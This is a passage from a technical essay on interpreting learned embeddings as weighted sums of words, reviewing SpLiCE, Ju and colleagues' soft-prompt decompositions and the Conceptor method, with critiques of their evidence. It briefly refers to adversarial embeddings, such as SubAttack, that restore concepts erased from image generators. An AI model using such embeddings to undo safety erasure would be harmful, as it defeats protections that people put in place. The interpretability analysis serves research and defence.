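The vector $v=(2,1)$ equals $2a+b$, $a+c$, and $1.5a+0.5b+0.5c$. Because $a+b-c=0$, adding any multiple of $a+b-c$ does not change the sum, so the full set of solutions is $(2-t)a+(1-t)b+tc$ for every number $t$.

The token nearest to $v$ is $c$, at a distance of 1, while $a$ is 1.41 away and $b$ is 2 away. Cosine and the dot product also rank $c$ first, yet the first sum doesn't contain $c$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ were "stone", "tower" and "church", one person could describe $v$ as two parts stone and one part tower, and another could describe it as stone plus church. Both would be exactly right, and the model couldn't respond differently to the two sums, because they are the same vector. A developer therefore can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether an embedding contains "church",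 because the answer depends on what else one requires of the coefficients.

### Non-negative coefficients

Methods commonly require that no coefficient be negative. A positive coefficient is easy to understand as an amount of something, but it's unclear what "minus 0.5 tiger" would mean. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) gives this reason for restricting its method, which decomposes the vectors that CLIP outputs for whole images. The paper also tests whether a minus sign could stand for the opposite word. For 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine between CLIP's output vectors for the two words was 0.72, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word gave a vector even closer to the original, with a cosine of 0.87.

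In the toy example, the requirement restricts $t$ to values between 0 and 1. That still leaves infinitely many solutions, but all of them contain at least one unit of "stone", while "tower" and "church" can each drop to zero.

The drawback is that some vectors may become unreachable. Non-negative sums of $a$, $b$ and $c$ fill only the upper right quarter of the plane, so they never produce $(-1,0)$. Hare and Sun (2025), in *On the Computation of Cosine Measures in High Dimensions*, cite the result that non-negative sums reach the whole space if and only if every direction has a positive dot product with at least one of the vectors. Equivalently, they miss part of the space exactly when some direction has a dot product of zero or more with every token, as $(1,1)$ does in the example. Adding a fourth token $d=(-1,-1)$ would make the whole plane reachable, and $(-1,0)$ would then be $b+d$. *Simple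 Complexity Analysis of Simplified Direct Search* (2014) gives a geometric version of the condition, in which the smallest convex shape around the tokens must have the origin in its interior.

Hare and Sun also list an equivalent condition, which is that the tokens span the space and some combination of them with only positive coefficients equals zero. Adding a large enough multiple of that combination to any decomposition makes all its coefficients positive without changing the vector. Larger multiples also work, so whenever non-negative sums can reach every vector, each vector again has infinitely many non-negative decompositions.

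Real embeddings may not meet the condition. Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors lie in one cone and its text vectors in another, so non-negative sums of text vectors could not match image vectors until the researchers subtracted each group's average from its vectors. Each model's token embeddings must be checked separately.

### Vectors that point away from something

A vector may also work partly by pointing away from a concept, which non-negative coefficients can't express. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Their main example was meant to make Gemma 2 2B more willing to accept correction. They took the model's activations on answers that showed this willingness, subtracted the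 activations on answers that didn't, and averaged the differences. Then they decomposed the result with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as weighted sums of learned features, using only non-negative coefficients.

Of the features that were active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the unwilling answers. The steering vector should therefore have negative coefficients for them, but the autoencoder gave them zero, as if they were irrelevant. It also gave a positive coefficient to a feature that was rarely active on any of the answers. That feature had a cosine of −0.82 with another feature, which the steering vector pointed away from.

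This error can be large. Let $f$ and $g$ be vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.82, and let $v=-f$. With only non-negative coefficients, the best fit is $0.82g$, which accounts for $0.82^2$, or 67%, of the squared length of $v$. The decomposition would consist of $g$ and look fairly successful, even though $v$ represents only the absence of $f$.

Steering vectors of this kind must have negative parts because they are differences. Learned embeddings in general need not have them, but they are plausible in an embedding learned for an erased model. If fine-tuning has made the direction of "church" counterproductive, the vector that restores churches might consist of related words minus some of "church". One can check for this by fitting the vector with and without negative coefficients. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative coefficients for images, the match improved only marginally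 and the listed concepts agreed less well with human captions. Captions are a biased measure here, though, since people rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain.

### Short lists and small vocabularies

Matching an arbitrary vector exactly generally takes as many tokens as there are dimensions, and 768 weighted words are too many to interpret. A readable decomposition has to be sparse, meaning that all but a few coefficients are zero, so it usually matches the vector only approximately.

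One might hope that the shortest list would at least be unique. Zhao (2012), in *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions*, reviews when this is guaranteed. The best-known test uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two tokens. A decomposition into $k$ tokens is certain to be the only one that short if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The guarantee covers a list of three words only if $\mu$ is below 0.2. Vocabularies contain many near-synonyms, spelling variants and plurals, and at $\mu=0.9$ the guarantee covers only lists of a single word. A longer list may still be unique, but this isn't guaranteed. In the toy example, the list isn't unique because both $2a+b$ and $a+c$ use two tokens.

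Finding the shortest list is also too slow for large problems, so most methods instead penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients (the L1 penalty). This sum is 3 for $2a+b$ and 2 for $a+c$, so the penalty selects $a+c$. But the choice depends on the lengths of the token vectors. If $c$ were half as long, it would need a coefficient of 2, and both sums would be 3. The penalty therefore favours longer vectors regardless of their meaning. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by first scaling all token vectors to the same length.

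A smaller vocabulary also limits the possible decompositions. If there are no more tokens than embedding dimensions, and no token's vector is a combination of the others, each vector has at most one decomposition. But that decomposition then depends largely on which tokens are in the vocabulary. Without $b$, the vector $(2,1)$ can only be "stone plus church", and without $c$ it can only be "two parts stone, one part tower".

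SpLiCE combines these requirements. Bhalla and colleagues collected 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions and computed CLIP's output vector for each. For an image vector $z$ and a matrix $C$ of these concept vectors, the program solves

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. The concepts are fixed in advance, a feature that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts with methods that learn their own. Lists of 5 to 20 concepts often described images well. Pictures of curly-coated retrievers, for example, came out as combinations of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

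To see how much the words contributed, Bhalla and colleagues repeated the procedure with 15,000 random vectors in place of the concepts. Sums of random vectors often matched the image vectors as closely, measured by cosine similarity, as sums of concepts did. But CLIP classified images much less accurately when it used the reconstructions made from random vectors. So a close match doesn't show that the words in a sum are the right ones, and how the reconstructed vector behaves is more informative.

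### The Combination Hypothesis

Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, build behaviour into the search. They start from the finding of Prompt Waywardness that a soft prompt can decode to almost any text, and propose to read each of its vectors as a combination of many tokens. Their Combination Hypothesis states that for any soft prompt vector $p$ and any table $E$ of token embeddings there is a set of coefficients $r$ with

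$$\lVert r^\top E - p^\top\rVert \le \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from $p$ to its nearest token. They prove it by projecting $p$ onto the subspace that the tokens span. The statement is weaker than it looks, however. Giving the nearest token a coefficient of 1 and all others 0 already satisfies it, so it can't be false for any vector.

The more substantial part is how they choose among the decompositions. They minimise a loss with two parts:

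$$\lVert r^\top E - p^\top\rVert \;+\; \gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\,\sum_i r_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(p, x),\, M(e_i, x)\big)\right].$$

The first part measures how far the weighted sum is from the soft prompt. For the second part, Ju and colleagues put each token $i$ into the prompt by itself, run the model $M$ on a text $x$, and compare the output with the soft prompt's output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two outputs agree and grows as they differ. The sum in the second part spells out an average that Ju and colleagues write more compactly. They set $\gamma$ to 0.09.

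With non-negative coefficients, the second part of the loss works like an L1 penalty whose strength varies by word. The penalty is small for a word that makes the model behave as the soft prompt does, and large for a word with a different effect. This gives a reason to prefer one decomposition over another, which distance alone doesn't. The coefficients must be non-negative because a negative coefficient on an unsuitable word would lower the loss. But the penalty is based on each word's effect separately, so it doesn't account for effects that a sum of words can have and none of them has alone.

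Ju and colleagues keep the coefficients non-negative with the softplus function, whose output is always above zero, and add a small ordinary L1 penalty. Most coefficients therefore end up small, but none is exactly zero. The researchers also limit the vocabulary to the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's dataset. This saves computation and removes a lot of noise, but a soft prompt for film reviews can then only decompose into words that are common in film reviews. A word like "drama" appears in the result partly because it was in the vocabulary. Decomposing the same vector into frequent words from cookbooks would show how much the choice of vocabulary influences the result.

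### What the decompositions achieved

The experiments used BERT and four tasks: judging film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), judging product reviews (Amazon) and sorting news into four topics (AGNews). Each soft prompt had three vectors, usually trained on 100 examples per class. Ju and colleagues then replaced the vectors with their nearest tokens or with the weighted sums, and measured how well the model still did the task:

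| Task | Accuracy, soft prompt (%) | Accuracy, nearest tokens (%) | Accuracy, weighted sums (%) | Squared distance, nearest tokens | Squared distance, weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.36 | 49.86 | 75.18 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| IMDB | 71.50 | 50.12 | 66.77 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Amazon | 78.08 | 50.06 | 69.72 | 0.0036 | 0.0032 |
| AGNews | 86.46 | 49.55 | 74.21 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |

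On the three review tasks, the nearest tokens did no better than guessing, while the weighted sums kept most of the soft prompt's accuracy. Ju and colleagues take this as evidence that the sums reflect how the soft prompts work, but the distances between the two make that doubtful. On SST-2, the sum is only about 4% closer to the soft prompt than the nearest token is, and the gain is not much above 11% on any task, so the sum still misses most of the soft prompt. The accuracy probably comes from the second part of the loss, which favours words that push BERT towards the right answers. Since many different vectors can solve the same task, the sum may solve it differently from the soft prompt it is supposed to explain.

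Another experiment supports this suspicion. Ju and colleagues trained the coefficients directly on the tasks instead of fitting them to a soft prompt. With 50 or 100 examples per class, sums of 1,500 words scored from 2 points below to 7 points above ordinary soft prompts, and with the full datasets they scored 3 to 6 points below. Sums of only 500 words, which can't reach most of a 768-dimensional space, were nearly as accurate on the full SST-2 data as sums of 1,500 (83.25% against 83.80%). Evidently, good solutions to these tasks are easy to find in many parts of the space.

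The words in the decomposition are often more suggestive than the nearest tokens. For one of the SST-2 vectors, the words with the largest coefficients were "quality", "drama", "dark", "taste" and "material", while the nearest tokens were "of", "the", "his", "is" and "him". For AGNews, the nearest tokens were perhaps more suggestive. Those of one vector included "National" and "2005", which sound like news, while its decomposition began with "Free", "than" and "toward". Ju and colleagues acknowledge that many of the words for this task are hard to understand.

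They also kept only the top five words for each vector and retrained the coefficients. On SST-2 with 100 examples per class, this gave 74.79%, against 57.11% for five random words and 53.98% for the five nearest tokens. The selected words are clearly useful for the task, but the result can't confirm the original coefficients because the test used new ones.

Words like "taste" led Ju and colleagues to suspect that the soft prompt made BERT respond to any expression of approval, whether or not it concerned the film. They appended sentences of the opposite sentiment to the reviews, such as "The food tastes delicious" after a negative one. Accuracy fell from 78.36% to 52.28%, and from 86.91% to 2.53% for a soft prompt trained on the full dataset. The decomposition helped to find a real weakness, but it's less clear that the listed words had anything to do with it. A final sentence full of praise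 might have misled the model whichever words it contained. A sentence with the same sentiment but none of the listed words would have been a useful control.

The most impressive result is that the weighted sums transfer to other models. A soft prompt for BERT doesn't fit into a model with embeddings of a different size, but its coefficients can be applied to that model's own token embeddings. On Amazon reviews, the coefficients from BERT's smaller version gave 90.33% with RoBERTa-large, against 75.80% for the nearest tokens. On AGNews, they beat the nearest tokens by 18 to 24 points in all three of the other models. The words therefore contain information about the task that isn't specific to one model. But this is to be expected of ordinary words chosen for their effect on the task, even if the original vector isn't made of them. Raising $\gamma$ above 0.09 made the sums more accurate on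 the original model but less accurate on the others.

### Prompts whose words were known

To test the method against a right answer, Ju and colleagues decomposed prompts made of real words. For each position, they report how much of the total weight went to the correct word:

| Prompt | Share of first word (%) | Share of second word (%) | Share of third word (%) | Accuracy, original → sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
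| What / exactly / things | 41.30 | 0.91 | 30.10 | 67.98 → 63.76 |
| feeling / drama / quality | 22.78 | 4.53 | 21.75 | 61.56 → 64.03 |
| cat / what / things | 1.32 | 25.68 | 28.63 | 62.77 → 60.02 |

With 1,500 candidates, a random word would get 0.07% of the weight on average, so even "cat" was a little above chance. When a word got little weight, a related word sometimes got more. "Completely" got over 20% in place of "exactly", as did "film" in place of "drama". The decomposition for "cat" was a mix of unrelated words.

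These results are weak given how easy the problem is. Each vector is itself a token embedding, so nearest-token decoding would have identified all nine words, while the decomposition never gave the right word even half of the weight. Ju and colleagues explain the failure on "cat" by saying that the word doesn't help with film reviews, which leaves only the distance to guide the decomposition. But the distance is zero when "cat" has a coefficient of 1 and every other word has a coefficient of 0, so it should have been sufficient. Either the optimisation stopped short of the best solution, or the penalties pulled it away from "cat".

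For someone investigating an adversarial embedding, the shift from "drama" to "film" is harmless. The failure on "cat" matters because the investigation should find unexpected words, and the method recovers words that suit the known task but misses a word that doesn't.

### Is a sum of words like a sequence of words?

People read a list of weighted words as though the model had received all of them. Ju and colleagues offer an argument for this. If one joins two vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ end to end and applies a matrix $W$, which consists of a left half $W_1$ and a right half $W_2$, the result is

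$$W\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix} = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2 .$$

They write the right-hand side as $e(x_1)+e(x_2)$ and conclude that summing is in some sense equivalent to concatenating. But $W_1$ and $W_2$ are different matrices, so the two terms aren't the same function $e$. If $W_1$ leaves vectors unchanged and $W_2$ doubles them, concatenating $a$ and $b$ gives $a+2b$ and the reverse order gives $2a+b$, whereas a plain sum is the same in either order. Words in a prompt also have separate positions instead of being joined into one long vector, so the transformer can attend to one and ignore another. It can't do that with words that have already been summed.

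Experiments on this point give mixed results. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave the language model QwQ-32B weighted sums of possible next words while it was reasoning. At points where two words would have led to different continuations, they mixed the words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The internal vectors reflected both words in the first two or three layers, but then the heavier word's influence grew and the lighter word's declined, until the model continued nearly as if it had received only the heavier word. The two words were competing alternatives, though, and words that complement each other may behave differently.

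*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) finds that a mixture of words can also act as something between them. The model treated a vector between "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether it said the animal meowed depended on how close the vector was to each word. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) likewise argues that linear combinations of token embeddings can be meaningful inputs. The half puppy, half skunk from Calvin University's notebook is an example from image generation.

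An embedding is closest to a weighted sum of words at the output of CLIP's text encoder. Bhalla and colleagues appended one caption to another and found that the output vector was roughly a weighted sum of the two captions' separate output vectors, with weights of 0.59 and 0.47 and a cosine of 0.88. This supports adding up words in SpLiCE, which works with outputs. The result doesn't apply to a learned embedding, because it enters the encoder before the first layer.

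Weighted sums also differ from word embeddings in length. In the language model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averaged the embedding that marks a blank position with a mixture of the embeddings of the most likely words for that position. The average was shorter than both the blank embedding and the mixture at 99.4% of positions. Coefficients that add up to 1 therefore tend to give short vectors, and a long learned embedding needs larger coefficients. A percentage such as the 41.30% for "What" gives only a word's share of the total, so the percentages alone aren't enough to rebuild the vector.

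### Phrases instead of single words

Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, object that lists like those of Ju and colleagues are fragmentary and full of filler words. They use whole phrases instead. They ask GPT-4o for descriptions of each class in a task, such as positive reviews. A selection procedure then picks phrases that differ from one another and together cover the class well. A text encoder turns these phrases into a matrix $C$ of concept vectors, and the method approximates the soft prompt $P$ as $CQ$, where $Q$ contains the coefficients.

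The results are easier to read. For a news story about a gold medal for the swimmer Michael Phelps, the top phrase was "Live coverage and updates of ongoing sporting events." Accuracy was similar to that of the original soft prompts and of a word-based method with 1,500 words. For BERT-Large with a single prompt vector, the averages over five training sizes were:

| Task | Soft prompt | Phrases | 1,500 words |
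|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| IMDB | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.776 |
| AGNews | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

However, this is a weaker interpretation than a sum of words. Training changes $C$ as well as $Q$, so a concept vector may no longer correspond to the phrase it was named after. Chen, Li and He prove that suitable matrices $C$ and $Q$ always exist, but this is trivial with $C$ free, because given enough concepts one can copy the soft prompt's vectors into $C$. The loss also has no term for distance to the soft prompt. It rewards similar outputs and correct answers on the training data, and a model can learn to answer correctly without the soft prompt.

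The procedure also explains much of the good fit between phrases and stories. The phrases for a sports story come from the list that GPT-4o wrote for sports, so they are almost bound to be about sports. Within a class, the match is less reliable. For example, a business story about the price of oil got "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions" as its first phrase.

This limits the method's use on an unknown embedding, because one must know the class before asking for descriptions of it. If the embedding belongs to an image generator, the pictures it produces can reveal the class. The Conceptor method learns the coefficients from pictures of the concept.

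## Learning the weights from images: the Conceptor method

Chefer and colleagues developed Conceptor to find out what a concept such as "snake" or "president" consists of inside Stable Diffusion. The method starts from pictures of the concept and searches for a weighted sum of words that makes the model generate similar pictures, so it needs neither a list of classes nor a finished vector. Because the result is built as a sum of words, the words and their weights specify it completely, whereas the sums of Ju and colleagues missed most of the soft prompts they were meant to explain. As with any decomposition, other sums of words can still equal the same vector.

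Building the vector from words also limits its direction, because a sum with non-negative weights can only point in directions that lie between those of the words. The vector can still become too long, as many textual inversion embeddings do.

### From a hundred pictures to fifty words

First, the model itself generates 100 pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a snake". A small network then computes a coefficient for every token from that token's embedding $e_i$:

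$$r_i = f(e_i) = \sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1e_i)\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the network's two layers of weights. The function $\sigma$, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient can be negative and many can be exactly zero. The weighted sum of all $N$ tokens becomes a pseudo-word,

$$v_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i e_i ,$$

and takes the place of "snake" in the prompt. As in textual inversion, the search minimises the denoising loss on the pictures, but it adjusts $W_1$ and $W_2$ instead of the vector itself. Training takes at most 500 steps, with six pictures in each.

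A sum of thousands of words would be unreadable, so Conceptor keeps only the 50 tokens with the largest coefficients. Their sum, $v_{50}$, is the final pseudo-word. Cutting off the rest could change the vector a great deal if thousands of small contributions added up, and a second loss term discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = 1 - \cos(v_{50}, v_{\text{all}})$$

The total loss is the denoising loss plus 0.001 times this term. The term only penalizes the discarded words for changing the direction of the sum and, unlike the L1 penalty, doesn't push the coefficients towards zero. If the discarded words add up to a vector half as long as $v_{50}$ and perpendicular to it, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, and the penalty is 0.11 before weighting.

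The sparsity term's weight of 0.001 is large enough to matter because the denoising loss depends only slightly on the prompt. Chefer and colleagues plotted how much better various embeddings denoise pictures than a random token does, and the plot's scale runs only to 0.0016. When they left out the sparsity term, the 50 words no longer represented the full sum, and the resulting pictures were clearly less like the originals.

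### Why a network computes the coefficients

Chefer and colleagues also tried adjusting each coefficient directly, which is simpler than training a network. On 28 professions, this lowered the average similarity between the resulting pictures and the originals, measured with CLIP, from 87.0 to 78.0. They say the network does better because it makes the problem smaller, replacing about 50,000 unrelated coefficients with a single function on a much smaller space.

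The number of adjustable values can't be the whole explanation, however. To get rid of punctuation and other meaningless tokens, the program first narrows the vocabulary to 5,000 tokens. The experiments mostly used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose token embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, so a network with only five units in its hidden layer already has more than 5,000 weights. What probably matters more is that the network treats similar words alike. If the program adjusted the coefficients separately, each would change according to

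$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = g\cdot e_i , \qquad g=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_{\text{all}}} .$$

Without the network, any token whose embedding happened to point against $g$ would gain weight, whatever its meaning, and many of the thousands of tokens would point that way by chance. With the network, a change to $W_1$ that raises the coefficient of "gecko" usually also raises that of "lizard", because their embeddings are similar. The weight therefore tends to concentrate on groups of related words.

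This makes the lists more readable but their coherence less informative. Six species of bird in a decomposition aren't six independent findings, because the network could hardly have given weight to one without the others.

The choice of the 5,000 tokens has a similar effect. The program ranks the whole vocabulary by CLIP similarity to the average training picture and keeps the top tenth. A word ranked below that can't appear in the decomposition, even if it would have helped the model draw the pictures. This is a serious restriction for anyone looking for unexpected words. The coefficients do add information beyond the ranking. When Chefer and colleagues used only the 50 words that CLIP ranked highest, the similarity score fell from 87.0 to 80.1. But that comparison doesn't test the restriction to 5,000 tokens, which would require a run with the full vocabulary.

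### Removing words until the picture changes

Even 50 words are a lot to interpret, and not all of them affect every picture. Conceptor's single-image decomposition therefore looks for the words that affect a single picture. The program removes one token from the sum, generates the picture again from the same starting noise, and compares the result with the original. If their CLIP similarity is above 95, the token was unnecessary and stays out. The program repeats this with the other tokens until it can't remove any more.

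Only "twisted" and "gecko" remained for one picture of a snake, and only "hose" and "gecko" for another. For a camel, the remaining words were "giraffe" and "cashmere" in one picture and "ostrich" and "cashmere" in another, with "cashmere" supplying the colour and texture of the coat. For sweet peppers, they were "pepper" and "fingers", apparently because of the peppers' shape. These combinations reflect how the objects look, and a person describing the same objects would be unlikely to choose them.

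The procedure gives better evidence than the list alone because it changes the input and checks the effect. Two words with their weights are enough for that picture and that starting noise, but another pair might be enough too. If the sum contained both "gecko" and "lizard" and either could produce the snake's skin, the program would remove whichever it tried first and then have to keep the other. Repeating the procedure in several orders would show which words are interchangeable.

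Chefer and colleagues also used single-image decomposition to measure how often a kind of word affects the picture. They generated 100 pictures for "painter" with a prompt that named no artist, and 67 had at least one famous artist's name in their decomposition. Removing these names completely changed the painting in the picture, and sometimes the painting disappeared.

### Turning one coefficient up or down

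The other way to connect a word with its effect is to change its coefficient gradually while keeping the starting noise and all the other coefficients fixed. In the sum for "professor", the word "nerdy" controlled the glasses, the suit, the baldness and the library in the background.

This is particularly useful for words with two meanings. A picture generated for "crane" shows only a construction machine, but lowering the coefficient of "stork" changes the machine's structure. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the model combines the appearance of the machine with the shape of the bird. For "big apple", the model draws the two meanings separately, as an apple and New York City.

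*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) independently supports this interpretation. White and Cotterell added the text encoder's outputs for two different words and found that Stable Diffusion could draw both things in one picture. They also showed that the encoder represents an ambiguous word as a superposition of its meanings, which they could edit to favour one of them. Their test differs from Conceptor's because they added the encoder's outputs, whereas Conceptor adds word embeddings before they enter the encoder.

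"President" is a different kind of mixture, in which the largest coefficients belonged to names, including Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon and Lincoln. In one picture, removing "Trump" left a president who resembled Obama. Composers, rappers, film stars and basketball players also decomposed into the names of famous people, and removing the names made the pictures much less like the originals. Chefer and colleagues infer that the model has memorised individuals and blends them.

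That may be right, but the names had some of the largest weights, and removing any heavily weighted words would probably have damaged the pictures. A fairer test would compare removing the names with removing equally weighted words that aren't names. Names may also just be efficient descriptions. Few single tokens convey an older man in a dark suit in front of a flag as well as "Nixon" does, so the search might select the name even if the model doesn't rely on Nixon when it processes the word "president".

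The size of a change in a coefficient is a poor guide to the size of its effect. *ELROND* (Skierś, Trzciński and Deja, 2026) moved a text embedding in equal steps from "Person" to "Old person" and measured the resulting pictures with CLIP. On a scale where a straight path scores 1, the path of the pictures scored 0.17, and successive steps pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of −0.47. The people in the pictures still seemed to age smoothly. Removing a word may therefore have a large effect even if halving its coefficient has little measurable effect.

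### The evaluation on 188 concepts

Chefer and colleagues set three criteria for a good decomposition:

- Meaningfulness: people can understand each element.
- Faithfulness: the sum reproduces the features of the concept's pictures, and its own pictures are typical of the concept.
- Robustness: the result doesn't depend on the choice of training pictures or on the network's random starting weights.

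Conceptor was tested on 188 concepts, including professions, emotions, everyday objects and elaborate prompts such as "elegance on a plate". The faithfulness test generates pictures from 100 new starting noises, once with the original prompt and once with the pseudo-word. CLIP similarity and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compare the two pictures from each starting noise. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower score is better.

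One competing method, PEZ, searches for a prompt made of real tokens. Two others use captions from the model BLIP-2. One represents the whole concept with a single sentence, and the other with a pseudo-word that weights caption words by frequency. Chefer and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and NMF, which are standard ways of splitting data into components, to the U-Net's internal activations.

| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID, all concepts (lower is better) |
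|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, weighted words | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |
| BLIP-2, sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| Conceptor | **86.2** | **0.44** | **9.8** |

Conceptor's most impressive result is its FID of 9.8. This is close to the best possible score, since two sets of pictures generated from the original prompts differ by 7.1 just because of their different starting noises. The CLIP scores need more caution because CLIP was also used to select the network. During training, the program saves a version every 50 steps and keeps the one whose pictures have the highest CLIP similarity to the originals. Conceptor also scores best on LPIPS and FID, which were not used in that selection.

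In the meaningfulness test, participants saw six pictures of a concept and chose which of three texts best captured the pictures' features. They chose Conceptor's list in 112 of 160 responses, the BLIP-2 caption in 43 and PEZ's text in 5. The example of "rapper" shows why. Conceptor's list included "Tupac", "Drake", "hood" and "hat", while the caption was only "man, hat, shirt" and PEZ gave fragments like "marin" and "sturridge". But participants were judging how well the words described the pictures, so a good list written by someone who had never used the model could have won too.

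Chefer and colleagues tested robustness by repeating each decomposition with two new sets of training pictures and new starting weights. On average, 8.0 of the ten heaviest words from the first run reappeared in a new run for concrete concepts, and 7.2 for abstract ones. Two random lists of ten from 5,000 tokens would share 0.02 words on average. Of all 50 words, only 58% reappeared for concrete concepts and 51% for abstract ones, so the lower half of a list is not very reliable.

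The number of words kept also matters. On the 28 professions, keeping only ten words lowered the CLIP similarity from 87.0 to 82.9, and keeping a hundred gave 85.6. The top ten words alone therefore describe a noticeably worse pseudo-word.

### The same concept in different words

The robustness test changes the pictures and the starting weights but keeps the model and the loss. Chefer and colleagues also varied these. In one experiment, they replaced the denoising loss with a loss that compares the U-Net's predicted picture with the original through CLIP. In another, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder. The first five words they list for two of the concepts are:

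| Concept | Stable Diffusion 2.1, denoising loss | Stable Diffusion 2.1, CLIP loss | Stable Diffusion 1.4, denoising loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Monet, Picasso, paint, Impressionism, artist | Monet, painter, Picasso, watercolor, Impressionist | painting, watercolor, sketch, studio, pastels |
| Bird | teal, beak, brown, stripped, dove | kingfisher, bunting, bluebird, starling, magpie | avian, birdie, jay, phoebe, pilgrim |

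The Conceptor paper concludes that the method is insensitive to the choice of loss. That holds for the general subject, but not for the individual words. In version 1.4, "president" still decomposes mostly into the names of American presidents. But even the longer lists printed for "bird" share only "finch" across the two losses, and the famous painters, one of the most striking findings in version 2.1, do not appear among the words printed for 1.4. Most of the erased models in the earlier sections come from version 1.4, so results from 2.1 may not apply to them.

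### Good pictures from the wrong words

Chefer and colleagues judge faithfulness by the images. A decomposition counts as faithful if the weighted sum of word embeddings produces the right images, whether or not the listed words explain why. An ordinary textual inversion embedding would probably do at least as well on all three image measures, even though it isn't broken down into words.

The ablations lack a useful control, a random vocabulary like the one Bhalla and colleagues used to check SpLiCE. If weighted sums of random vectors could also make Stable Diffusion draw snakes, we could learn little about "twisted" and "gecko" from the picture scores.

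It is also unclear whether the sum describes how the model represents a snake. The simplest decomposition of "snake" gives the word "snake" a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, which reproduces the original prompt exactly. Conceptor finds other solutions because they have a lower loss. On new pictures, its pseudo-words denoised better than the concepts' own names, and embeddings that Chefer and colleagues optimised without restriction did better still. They explain that a word that generated a picture from one starting noise isn't necessarily the best word for removing other noise from it. For example, when they added noise to a picture of a nurse and removed it with the prompt "a photo of a nurse", the model sometimes introduced hats or face masks, whereas the pseudo-word preserved the original features.

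The decomposition therefore describes a vector that is good at restoring pictures of snakes, which differs from the embedding of "snake". Unrestricted embeddings still have an advantage over Conceptor's sums, so they evidently contain something useful that the sums don't capture. This is relevant to adversarial embeddings, which come from the same kind of search.

The words can be plausible even when the reconstruction is poor. Chefer and colleagues tried three objects from outside the model's own pictures: a particular dog, a toy sloth and an unusual monster doll. The less familiar the object, the less the generated pictures resembled it, but the words stayed sensible. The doll's list included "woolly" for its fur, and "crab" and "shrimp" for its odd limbs. Someone who saw only this list would have no reason to suspect that the sum had failed to reproduce the doll.

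Words in a sum also don't always keep their ordinary meaning. By itself, "link" makes the model draw Link, the hero of a video game, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. Typing each listed word into a prompt is a reasonable test for a nearest token, but it would give the wrong answer here. The vocabulary consists of single tokens, so "palm" and "tree" can be elements but "palm tree" can't.

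These problems matter most when a listed word has no visible effect. Chefer and colleagues use Conceptor to look for social biases. Its list for secretaries included "womens", "girl" and "ladies", and lowering the coefficients of such words produced more varied pictures, which confirms that the words had an effect. But the researchers also report a link between "journalist" and "jews", which they count as a bias that need not be visible in the pictures. Without a visible effect, it's hard to tell a hidden association from a token that got a little weight by accident.

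### Later work and unknown embeddings

Recent papers have some of the same limits. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) decomposes CLIP's image embeddings into concepts, and acknowledges that some concepts may be missing from the vocabulary or hard to put into words. It also doesn't establish a strict causal relation between the decomposition and the model's behavior. Conceptor's removal test goes further toward showing causation, at least for single images.

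Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, object that methods like Conceptor need a separate optimisation for each concept and can't answer open-ended questions. They used about 2.5 million question-answer pairs to train a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while it is still generating a picture. Conceptor needs only 100 pictures for each concept.

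One could use Conceptor to interpret an unknown adversarial embedding by generating 100 pictures from the embedding and decomposing them. But the resulting words would describe a second vector with a similar effect, not the original embedding. Two embeddings that bring back churches in entirely different ways could get the same list of words because their pictures look alike. In SubAttack, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the coefficient network to build the adversarial embedding itself, so the vector that restores the erased concept is already a sum of words.

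## Testing whether the listed words explain the embedding

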